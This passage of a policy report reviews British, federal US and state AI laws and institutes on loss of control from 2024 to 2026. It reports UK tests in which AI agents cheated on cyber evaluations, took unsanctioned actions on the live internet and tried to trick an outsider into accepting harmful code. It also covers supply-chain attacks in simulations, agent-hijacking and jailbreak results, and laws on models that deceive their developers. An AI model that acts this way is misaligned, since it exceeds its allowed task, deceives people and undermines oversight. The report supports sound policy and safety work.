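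Only one of the 25 earlier posts, from August 2024, was mainly about loss of control. The comparison is loose, since a new institute has a lot of hiring and partnerships to announce, but the institute published far more on the subject after it changed its name.

In November 2025 the institute reported on its tests for misalignment in three versions of Anthropic's Claude, including one that Anthropic had not yet released. In April 2026 it described how it tests whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. In July it published early lessons from trying to get past the systems AI companies use to monitor models inside their laboratories.

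### Two findings from the summer of 2026

On 21 July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A week later its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. The cause was the incident mentioned in the first section, in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, gives the details.

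The institute ran one cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took actions outside its task, 19 in total, and some of them targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a person outside the institute into accepting harmful code, but the person refused. The institute found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

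The institute's staff wrote that they had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". Eight months earlier, they had found no evidence of models sandbagging or copying themselves spontaneously. Deceiving an outsider is different from both, so the findings don't contradict each other, but the new one makes the earlier one less reassuring.

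The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the models were not set up as they are for ordinary customers. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. The investigators could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

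The institute's staff, who build Britain's tests for loss of control, had temporarily lost control of the agents in one of their own tests, and they partly blamed themselves. They had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough, and nobody was monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

The exercise was designed to find out how useful models would be to a cyberattacker, a question about misuse, but it produced some of the institute's best evidence on misalignment. A funder who supported only tests of hacking might therefore also learn something about loss of control, but only if the testers read records of the agents' actions as well as their scores. UK AISI said it was analysing the incident as both a security problem and an alignment problem, and on 23 October it published a separate study of why Mythos 5 had behaved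 as it did.

On 28 September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach their target through software it relies on. Simulations can't hurt anyone outside them, and they let testers compare several models in the same situation, but a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently from one that thinks its actions are real. The agents in the August report were acting on the real internet, so the two findings together are more persuasive than either alone.

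Khlaaf feared that partnerships with industry would lead to lenient testing. Anthropic has an agreement with the government and helps to fund the Alignment Project, as does OpenAI, yet the institute published unflattering findings about both companies' models. Those findings don't settle her concern about defence, because the results of the institute's defence work are mostly secret. Kyle had said in Munich that Britain would share some test results with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

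### Research without a law

UK AISI still needs a developer's consent to test a model and still can't stop a release. But unlike in 2023, it now has teams that specialise in the kind of deception the model in the test case shows, and they would probably notice it and investigate.

Ministers were still promising to legislate in July 2025, but the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

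In the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, government officials wrote that Britain funds research on "potential loss of control", while existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. This separation of research from law works tolerably for a biased hiring tool, which an existing regulator may already have the power to investigate, but less well for a model that deceives its developer inside a laboratory, because no regulator is obviously responsible for that.

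One argument for keeping the institute's work voluntary is that companies may show more to scientists who can't punish them, and UK AISI is useful because it has access to models before release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The argument for voluntary work is a reason not to turn UK AISI into a regulator, but a weaker reason not to create a separate one.

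The government announced more measures on 12 October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that they included planned changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. The AI minister presented frontier AI as a question of both national security and democratic power, according to Woollacott's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (2026).

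Later that month HM Treasury again emphasised attackers. Its *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised to keep the country safe from "hostile threats" and named cyber and biological dangers. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the package included another £120 million for UK AISI. Ministers still described the institute's work mainly in terms of misuse, much as they had in February 2025, although its scientists had just spent the summer dealing with agents that no attacker had directed.

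MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for much more on 18 November. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), they recommended an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The report's summary cites AI agents that had broken out of test environments and entered government systems, so loss of control was part of the case for a law. The committee also argued on economic grounds that people and companies would not adopt AI they did not trust. It calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

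A House of Commons select committee found ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Nobody has a legal power to examine a model, companies need not report incidents or near misses, and no official can halt unsafe development. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company applied its own threshold and judged its own compliance. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar weakness.

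The committee wanted a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, prohibit a release and suspend a service. These powers would apply while a company was still developing a system, so in the test case the regulator could act against the model in the laboratory. But the committee wanted ministers to decide which risks society should accept. If they defined unacceptable risk only in terms of weapons and cyberattacks, the new rules might still not cover the model.

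On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham was due to warn another parliamentary committee of "huge risks" from frontier models, which he said were advancing much faster than anyone expected. He acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough and wanted to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to discuss AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). The remarks quoted from his office included no promise of a bill.

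## Washington in 2025: the new testing centre and the AI Action Plan

The United States dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute less than four months after Britain did the same. The American change was part of a larger shift in policy, as President Donald Trump had by then revoked the executive order that included evasion of human control in a legal definition, and had made dominance in AI the declared aim of federal policy. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that does not mention loss of control, although it recommends some research that would help prevent it.

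### The order on dominance

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The revocation is section 2(ggg) of a longer order, about sixtieth in a list of cancellations, according to Counsel Stack's annotated statutes. Trump was cancelling Biden's policies in general, so the early date is weak evidence of his views on AI.

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later, is more informative. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The two-page order contains nothing about misuse or loss of control, and it uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order.

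Trump told three advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI, as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

The main result for the developer in the test case was that it no longer had to report to the government. Neither the new order nor the plan that followed replaced that requirement.

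### From safety institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST, the standards agency. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

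Much of CAISI's job carried over from Biden's memorandum of October 2024. The centre remained the industry's main contact in government, and it would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models. But Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those were the first three dangers on Biden's list, and Lutnick omitted the fourth, "system autonomy". He also left out two of the memorandum's tasks: testing whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models, and advising developers on harassment and impersonation.

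Autonomy may have disappeared because the risks had to be "demonstrable". A tester can show that a model writes working malicious code, whereas in mid-2025 most of the evidence for deception came from contrived experiments. Still, "such as" leaves the list open, and what is demonstrable changes as evidence accumulates. The unsanctioned actions that UK AISI recorded in its own exercise in 2026 would count as demonstrable on any ordinary reading.

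CAISI's new tasks were to compare American and "adversary" AI systems, track the adoption of foreign AI and assess international competition. It would also look for weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently than it does in ordinary use. CAISI would also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

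With a backdoor, as with the deception in the test case, a model can behave well under test and badly afterwards. Investigators would use some of the same methods to look for either, but the suspected causes differ. Lutnick wanted CAISI to look for behaviour that a hostile state might have planted in a foreign model. He gave no similar instruction about hidden behaviour that arose by accident in training.

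In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) called the change a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), MacKenzie instead welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

MacKenzie is right if the core mission was testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Carvao is right about the tasks Lutnick added, but he gives too much credit to the old institute, which depended on companies' consent and could not stop a release either. The comparison favours Carvao on loss of control, because the one item that pointed to it had been removed.

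The centre's position was also insecure. Staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, noted that its survival had been in doubt until the June announcement and that no statute established it. A later commerce secretary could therefore change its tasks again without asking Congress.

### What the Action Plan contains

The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), on 23 July. Its three pillars are accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Hujber, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, puts the number of actions at over 90. The text has 103 bulleted recommendations, one of which is a duplicate. The table sorts the other 102 by the main subject of their section.

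| Subject | Actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and adoption | 38 | Less regulation; open models; scientific data; retraining; AI in government offices |
| Infrastructure | 19 | Permits for data centres; the power grid; chip factories; training electricians |
| Military use and rivals | 16 | AI in the armed forces; export packages; chip controls; countering China in international bodies |
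| Security and misuse | 18 | Cybersecurity; incident response; DNA screening; deepfakes; national security tests |
| General evaluations | 5 | Guidelines for agencies; testbeds; measurement science |
| Interpretability, control and robustness | 3 | DARPA programme; research strategy; hackathon |
| Free speech and bias | 3 | Procurement rules; tests of Chinese models for censorship |

The first three rows account for 73 actions, a little over 70 percent. The count is crude because it gives a guidance note the same weight as a research programme that could run for years, and the plan has no budget figures to weight the actions by. A few actions would also fit in another row, such as two under adoption that concern gathering intelligence on foreign AI projects and comparing how quickly rival militaries adopt the technology. Reclassifying a handful would not change the overall pattern.

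Some of the plan's growth measures could make loss of control more likely. The British discussion paper of 2023 described a gradual route to it, in which people hand over too many decisions to AI. The White House wants the Defense Department to list its main workflows for automation and, once AI can do one successfully, to "permanently transition" it as quickly as practicable. The plan also calls for military AI to be secure and reliable, but its recommendation on workflows doesn't require the department to keep staff who could take the work back.

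The White House also encouraged developers to publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because they could help start-ups and academic researchers and spread American standards abroad. A developer that finds a dangerous tendency in a model after publishing its weights cannot recall the copies. The White House left the decision to release "fundamentally up to the developer".

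The plan contains two strategies toward rivals, and they are in tension. One is to deny China advanced technology through new controls on the components of chip-making machines and possibly location checks on advanced chips. The other is to sell American chips, models and software to allies so that they do not buy from China. The law firm Steptoe saw the emphasis on exports as a possible departure from Biden's approach. Onni Aarne of IAPS pointed out that officials had not settled which chips companies could sell to China itself. The administration had recently reversed its position and allowed sales of Nvidia's H20. Steptoe also expected civil and criminal penalties under the export rules, so, as in 2023, the firmest rules served competition.

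### The reasons behind the safety passages

The section on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to confuse a model) makes three recommendations. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, would lead a technology programme on these subjects with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The government's next research strategy would prioritise the same subjects. Agencies would also hold a hackathon in which academics look for faults in AI systems.

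The stated reason for the research is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and national security. This is mostly a concern about reliability on the battlefield and in intelligence work. The same research could help against misalignment, but a general and an alignment researcher would disagree about a model that performs reliably because it is hiding something. A programme built around reliability might test whether a drone can recognise a vehicle through smoke, but not whether its software behaves differently when it detects no monitoring. The stated reason will affect which proposals DARPA chooses.

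In the plan's section on evaluations, the White House describes them as a way to measure the reliability and performance of AI in regulated industries, and does not give misuse or loss of control as a reason for them. It proposes testbeds for fields such as farming, transport and health care, and says regulators "should explore" using evaluations when they apply existing law. In ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Brandie Nonnecke compared the proposed system to American drug approval. The comparison goes too far, because a company cannot sell a new drug without approval, while the plan does not require an evaluation before an AI product is sold.

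The AI Action Plan's section on national security risks in frontier models is mainly concerned with misuse. It names cyberattacks, "novel security vulnerabilities", and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also makes an argument about competition: because America leads in AI, the risks in its best models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. CAISI would therefore test American models with the developers' cooperation, partly to learn what other states might be able to do. This argument works well for abilities such as hacking, but less well for misalignment, because an unwanted tendency may come from one company's training methods and may not appear in a rival's model.

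Two other passages could cover loss of control. In the introduction, three officials, including Marco Rubio as national security adviser, call for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The section on incident response starts from the possibility that "systems fail", which can happen without an attacker. But the actions that follow rely on cybersecurity teams and their playbooks, and aim to limit damage to critical services.

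Elsewhere, the plan uses terms from safety research with other meanings. It refers to the "alignment" of an AI model only once, in a proposal to test Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. It lists "insider threats" alongside hackers as dangers to AI companies, and seems to mean human insiders. The EU's Code of Practice, published two weeks earlier, counts the model itself as a possible insider threat.

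The firmest proposal in these passages would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers. The White House asks for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Steptoe noted uncertainties, such as how the rule would reach the many suppliers outside the United States. The requirement is aimed at misuse, and the plan has no equivalent for misalignment.

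### Is it AI safety by another name?

In its analysis of the plan, Steptoe noted that the phrase "AI safety" did not appear, which fits Vance's speech in Paris. But the firm found that the plan did cover interpretability, control, model evaluation and weapons risks, all familiar topics in AI safety, and concluded that the administration was concerned about a range of safety issues. Most of the measures were guidance, standards and voluntary tests, but Steptoe thought binding national security rules might follow and address some of the same problems.

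Bullock (2025), writing for the Institute for Law & AI, was similarly positive in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. He listed the tests for national security risks first and interpretability second. He also liked the plan's preparation for incidents because it would make the country more resilient without directly burdening companies. He added that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

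IAPS staff also found much to like, but two of them, Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien, made the best argument against the label. They wrote that the focus on a race with China downplays the danger that powerful AI systems outside human control could threaten both countries, and that Washington and Beijing might need to agree on limits. One such limit would keep models' chain of thought in human language, so that people can read the steps a model writes out on the way to an answer. The plan does not propose any agreement of this kind, and its section on international bodies is titled "Counter Chinese Influence".

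Their colleague Oscar Delaney also noted that officials wanted to learn a great deal about foreign AI projects but asked American developers for little transparency, even though the most advanced models may be unreleased ones that American companies use internally. He suggested legal protection for whistleblowers.

Under the plan, the government would buy models only from developers who keep them free from "top-down ideological bias". ARI's Nonnecke warned that such vague language could be used against legitimate ethical safeguards. She also objected to limiting federal money for states whose AI rules the White House considers burdensome, since that could punish states for protecting safety or civil rights.

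Steptoe's label fits the plan's tests for misuse and some of its research, but not loss of control, which officials neither name nor assign anyone to test for. A more charitable explanation for the silence is that a civil servant who wanted research on controlling AI could reasonably have presented it to this White House as a military need, because "safety" had become an unwelcome word. The stated reasons are therefore better evidence of which arguments officials expected to win than of what every official believed.

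### What the government did next

Within days, Jenny Marron of IAPS pointed out that the first three executive orders linked to the plan covered only the parts that promote and accelerate American AI. She asked whether the security parts would get orders too, and worried that agencies with shrinking budgets and staff would have to drop something. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In its opening lines, he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". One of the security topics, hacking, got an order in June 2026.

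The largest scientific initiative was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. He told the Energy Department to connect federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models in one platform, where AI agents would help test hypotheses and automate research. The mission takes up the plan's proposals for automated laboratories and better scientific data. The order's security provisions, which cover matters such as cybersecurity and user vetting, would help keep out foreign spies but are not designed for an agent that departs from its instructions.

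CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the most visible result of the plan's testing proposals. The first full evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks. One American model also cost an average of 35 percent less to run at a similar level of performance.

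The testers then measured how well the models resisted agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. In simulations, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. The testers also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. When they used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

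A hijacked agent acts against its user, but it does so because a person has instructed it to, so both tests are about misuse. The remaining findings concerned competition and propaganda. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, and downloads of them had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. None of the headline findings concerned misalignment, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes without anyone telling it to.

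Lutnick used the results to argue that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department promotes American AI exports and so has an interest in that conclusion, which is a reason to treat the cost and adoption figures with some care, since they depend on the choice of models. The security findings are easier to check, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and outside researchers can repeat the attacks. However, CAISI also used some private benchmarks that those researchers cannot see.

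In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. In April 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. This gap gives the White House's "preview" argument a rough timescale. If the gap holds, a hacking ability that appears in the best American model will appear within a year in a Chinese model that anyone can download.

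In its assessment of GLM-5.2, by the Chinese developer Z.ai, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, delivered through emails, calendar events and documents. NIST explains that the testers used separate practice cases to choose the best attack for each task before measuring the result, much as a real attacker would prepare. Although Britain gave UK AISI a much broader remit than CAISI's, the two institutes then worked closely together on the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks.

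CAISI has also begun to help federal agencies choose AI products. According to NIST, it supports evaluations of models during purchasing under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. This work carries out part of the plan's section on evaluations. It could become more powerful than voluntary testing, because companies that want government contracts have a commercial reason to do well in the evaluations.

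The DARPA programme is harder to track because the White House gave it no budget, deadline or public reporting duty, and military research is often secret. Outsiders cannot tell from the plan alone whether DARPA is paying for substantial unpublished work on controlling AI or has put the money into making weapons more dependable.

### The test case under the plan

The plan requires nothing of the developer in the test case. *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, describes the plan's contents as "nonbinding policy goals". The developer could decline to work with CAISI, keep its test results private and still release the model.

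If the developer volunteers the model for testing anyway, CAISI would probably start with hacking, biology and chemistry, in which the model is weak, and find little to worry about. Its testers could also look for deception, since Lutnick's list of risks is open-ended. If they found it, they could warn the company and other agencies but not delay the release. The developer might find it harder to sell the model to the Defense Department, where an official who discovered the deception would have good reason to call the model unreliable. The rule against ideological bias would not help, because a model can deceive its overseers without favouring any political view.

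If a Chinese company had built the same model, the deception would fall within CAISI's remit, because CAISI has explicit instructions to look for covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. The government would probably publicise it. A misaligned American model could be just as hard to control, and companies and government offices in the United States would be more likely to use it. But federal policy does not legally require its developer to look for that behaviour, so any such duty would have to come from state law.

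## American state laws that name loss of control, 2024 to 2026

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that covers AI models evading human control. All three laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage that risk and to report certain incidents, but none lets an official block a release because a model is dangerous. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

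### The veto of SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supplied computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. This requirement directly addressed loss of control, and no state law passed later includes it.

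Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

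The objection about size is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A small model trained on biological data could help someone make a weapon, but a system able to evade its developer's safeguards would more likely be a large general-purpose one. The point about critical decisions also fits misalignment poorly, because a misaligned model can cause trouble in the laboratory before any bank or hospital uses it.

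Newsom wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on "demonstrable risks" as an example of the evidence he wanted. Eight months later, Howard Lutnick used the same phrase when he narrowed the institute's tasks.

### What SB 53 covers

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The legislature based Senate Bill 53 on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Like the vetoed bill, the law applies only to very large models, a limit Newsom may have found easier to accept when the duties were mostly about disclosure.

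In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

1. give expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
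2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The item on cyberattacks, like the autonomy item in Biden's 2024 memorandum, could cover either misuse or misalignment, though it seems to exclude a hacker who directs a model at every step. So the definition covers loss of control at least as much as misuse, which is unusual among government texts. But evading control counts only if it could lead to mass casualties or enormous damage.

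The law also requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first three require actual harm: death or injury caused by theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control. In the fourth, a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place. This kind requires no harm, but the deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

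The clause on deception applies only when a model deceives its developer, so it would not cover an attempt like the one in the British exercise in 2026, when an agent tried to deceive a person outside the institute. California also does not require a developer to report that a model copied its own weights to an outside server if the model hurt no one and did not deceive the developer, although the EU's Code of Practice does.

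### The New York and Illinois versions

New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026. Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Both acts use California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, including the clauses on models that evade control or deceive their developer. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

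| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amended 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
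| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First public summary of incidents due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in all three states must tell the authorities within 24 hours. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of who owns them and whom officials should contact.

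New York's law moved closer to California's as it went through the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the version signed in December covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power. The 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold.

An early draft published by the New York State Senate would have required developers to describe in detail how they test whether a model could evade their control. The final law kept loss of control in its definitions but replaced this requirement with broader, less detailed ones. Developers must describe how they assess dangerous capabilities in general and how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight inside the company.

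### The test case in California and Illinois

The developer in the test case used 2×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and has more than $1 billion in revenue, well above both thresholds. In California it must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must explain in the framework how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it manages a model that circumvents oversight during internal use, so it can't leave out loss of control, though it could under the Seoul commitments. But the developer sets its own capability thresholds, as it does under the EU's Code, and could argue that a model this weak at hacking and biology would not cause mass harm even if it escaped.

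When it releases the model, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Readers may learn about the deception there if the developer treated it as part of a catastrophic risk. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety or national security, but it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It could therefore break the law by claiming that its tests had found no sign of the model evading oversight.

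The developer probably would not have to file an incident report. The law exempts deception that tests were designed to provoke. That exemption would not apply if the model deceived engineers during ordinary work, but the developer could still argue that such a weak model had not increased the risk of catastrophe.

California's law clearly covers a model that its developer uses only internally, while the EU's law may not. The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

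An employee who assesses such risks could also report the deception to California's attorney general if they had reasonable cause to believe that it posed a specific and substantial danger or that the company had broken the law. The company may not retaliate. If a court finds that the report contributed to the employee's dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

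A large company could easily afford the penalty. If the developer promised in its framework to hold back any model that deceives its overseers and then released this model, California could fine it up to $1 million for the violation. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be more than 30 times as high.

In Illinois, the same definitions would apply to the developer, but its deadline would be shorter. From 2028, it would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the company cannot tie the auditor's payment to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report on the company's internal controls and any material departure from the law's requirements. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

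Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audits required by Illinois law "safety audits of frontier AI models", but they examine the developer's compliance. An auditor could check whether a company had tested for deception as it promised, but a company that had promised very little could still pass the audit and release its model.

The law firm Akerman compares SB 315's approach to federal securities law, under which companies disclose information and leave others to judge it. Investors can protect themselves by selling their shares, but someone harmed by an escaped model may never have used it or read its developer's report. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a "foundational but limited" regime and questions whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk.

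### SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills meant to ensure that AI auditors are competent and independent. Senate Bill 813 establishes a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models, with requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported.

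The table omits both bills because they deal mainly with assessors, not with what frontier developers must disclose. When Newsom signed SB 813, its sponsor, Senator McNerney, said that powerful AI systems "pose real threats to humanity", but his announcement does not mention loss of control. An assessor could examine the model in the test case for deception if its developer asked for an assessment. But a developer that already knew about the deception would have little reason to ask for an assessment unless customers or insurers began to insist on one.

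The companies favored the bills. According to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*, OpenAI promised at the signing to support international approaches to "preserving human control" and to deciding when development should slow or stop. The California bills don't require either of these.

### Washington's attempts to displace state law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. The vote is weak evidence that senators cared about loss of control, because no state had yet passed a frontier safety law and the moratorium also threatened popular rules, such as those on deepfakes.

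Trump tried again to curb state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money. The order's example of a harmful law was a Colorado statute on algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with models evading control.

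The order does not itself override state law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that any challenge to a state law would require further action by an agency or a court, and advises companies to assume that the California and New York rules still apply. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois and California passed their new laws in 2026. So the order did not deter these states, though it may have made others more cautious. Congress could still override the laws, and the federal bills of 2026 address that question.

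### A patchwork, and the race with China

Companies complain that a separate law in every state would give them many overlapping duties. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. Some supporters of the laws share the worry. Anthropic backed SB 53, but its co-founder Jack Clark said federal standards were still important to prevent a patchwork (Fortune, 2025).

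The three laws are more alike than the complaint about a patchwork suggests. They share their main definitions, and a developer that reports every critical incident within 72 hours will meet the ordinary deadline in all three states. California may let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, and Illinois allows something similar if the federal rules also require independent audits. Legislators in both states evidently see the appeal of a single set of rules, because they barred their cities from regulating frontier developers separately.

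The complaint is more persuasive about future requirements. New York's regulators can write further rules, and a bill published by the New York State Senate would add third-party verifiers to the RAISE Act. A developer might then need one kind of audit for Illinois and another for New York.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that critics also argue state laws could slow innovation while the United States is racing China. This objection was stronger against SB 1047, which would have required particular safeguards, than it is against laws that mostly require companies to write down what they do. Companies can keep trade secrets out of their published reports, and developers below the revenue threshold are exempt from most of the duties. Disclosure still takes time from scarce safety staff, and a state could tighten its law later.

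State politicians reply that they are acting because the federal government has not. McNerney said it was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. Newsom had noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which he thought gave the state a responsibility to regulate them. In these replies, neither man addressed how much ground American developers would lose to China, which depends partly on what the Chinese government requires of its own companies.

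## China's policy on loss of control, 2023 to 2026

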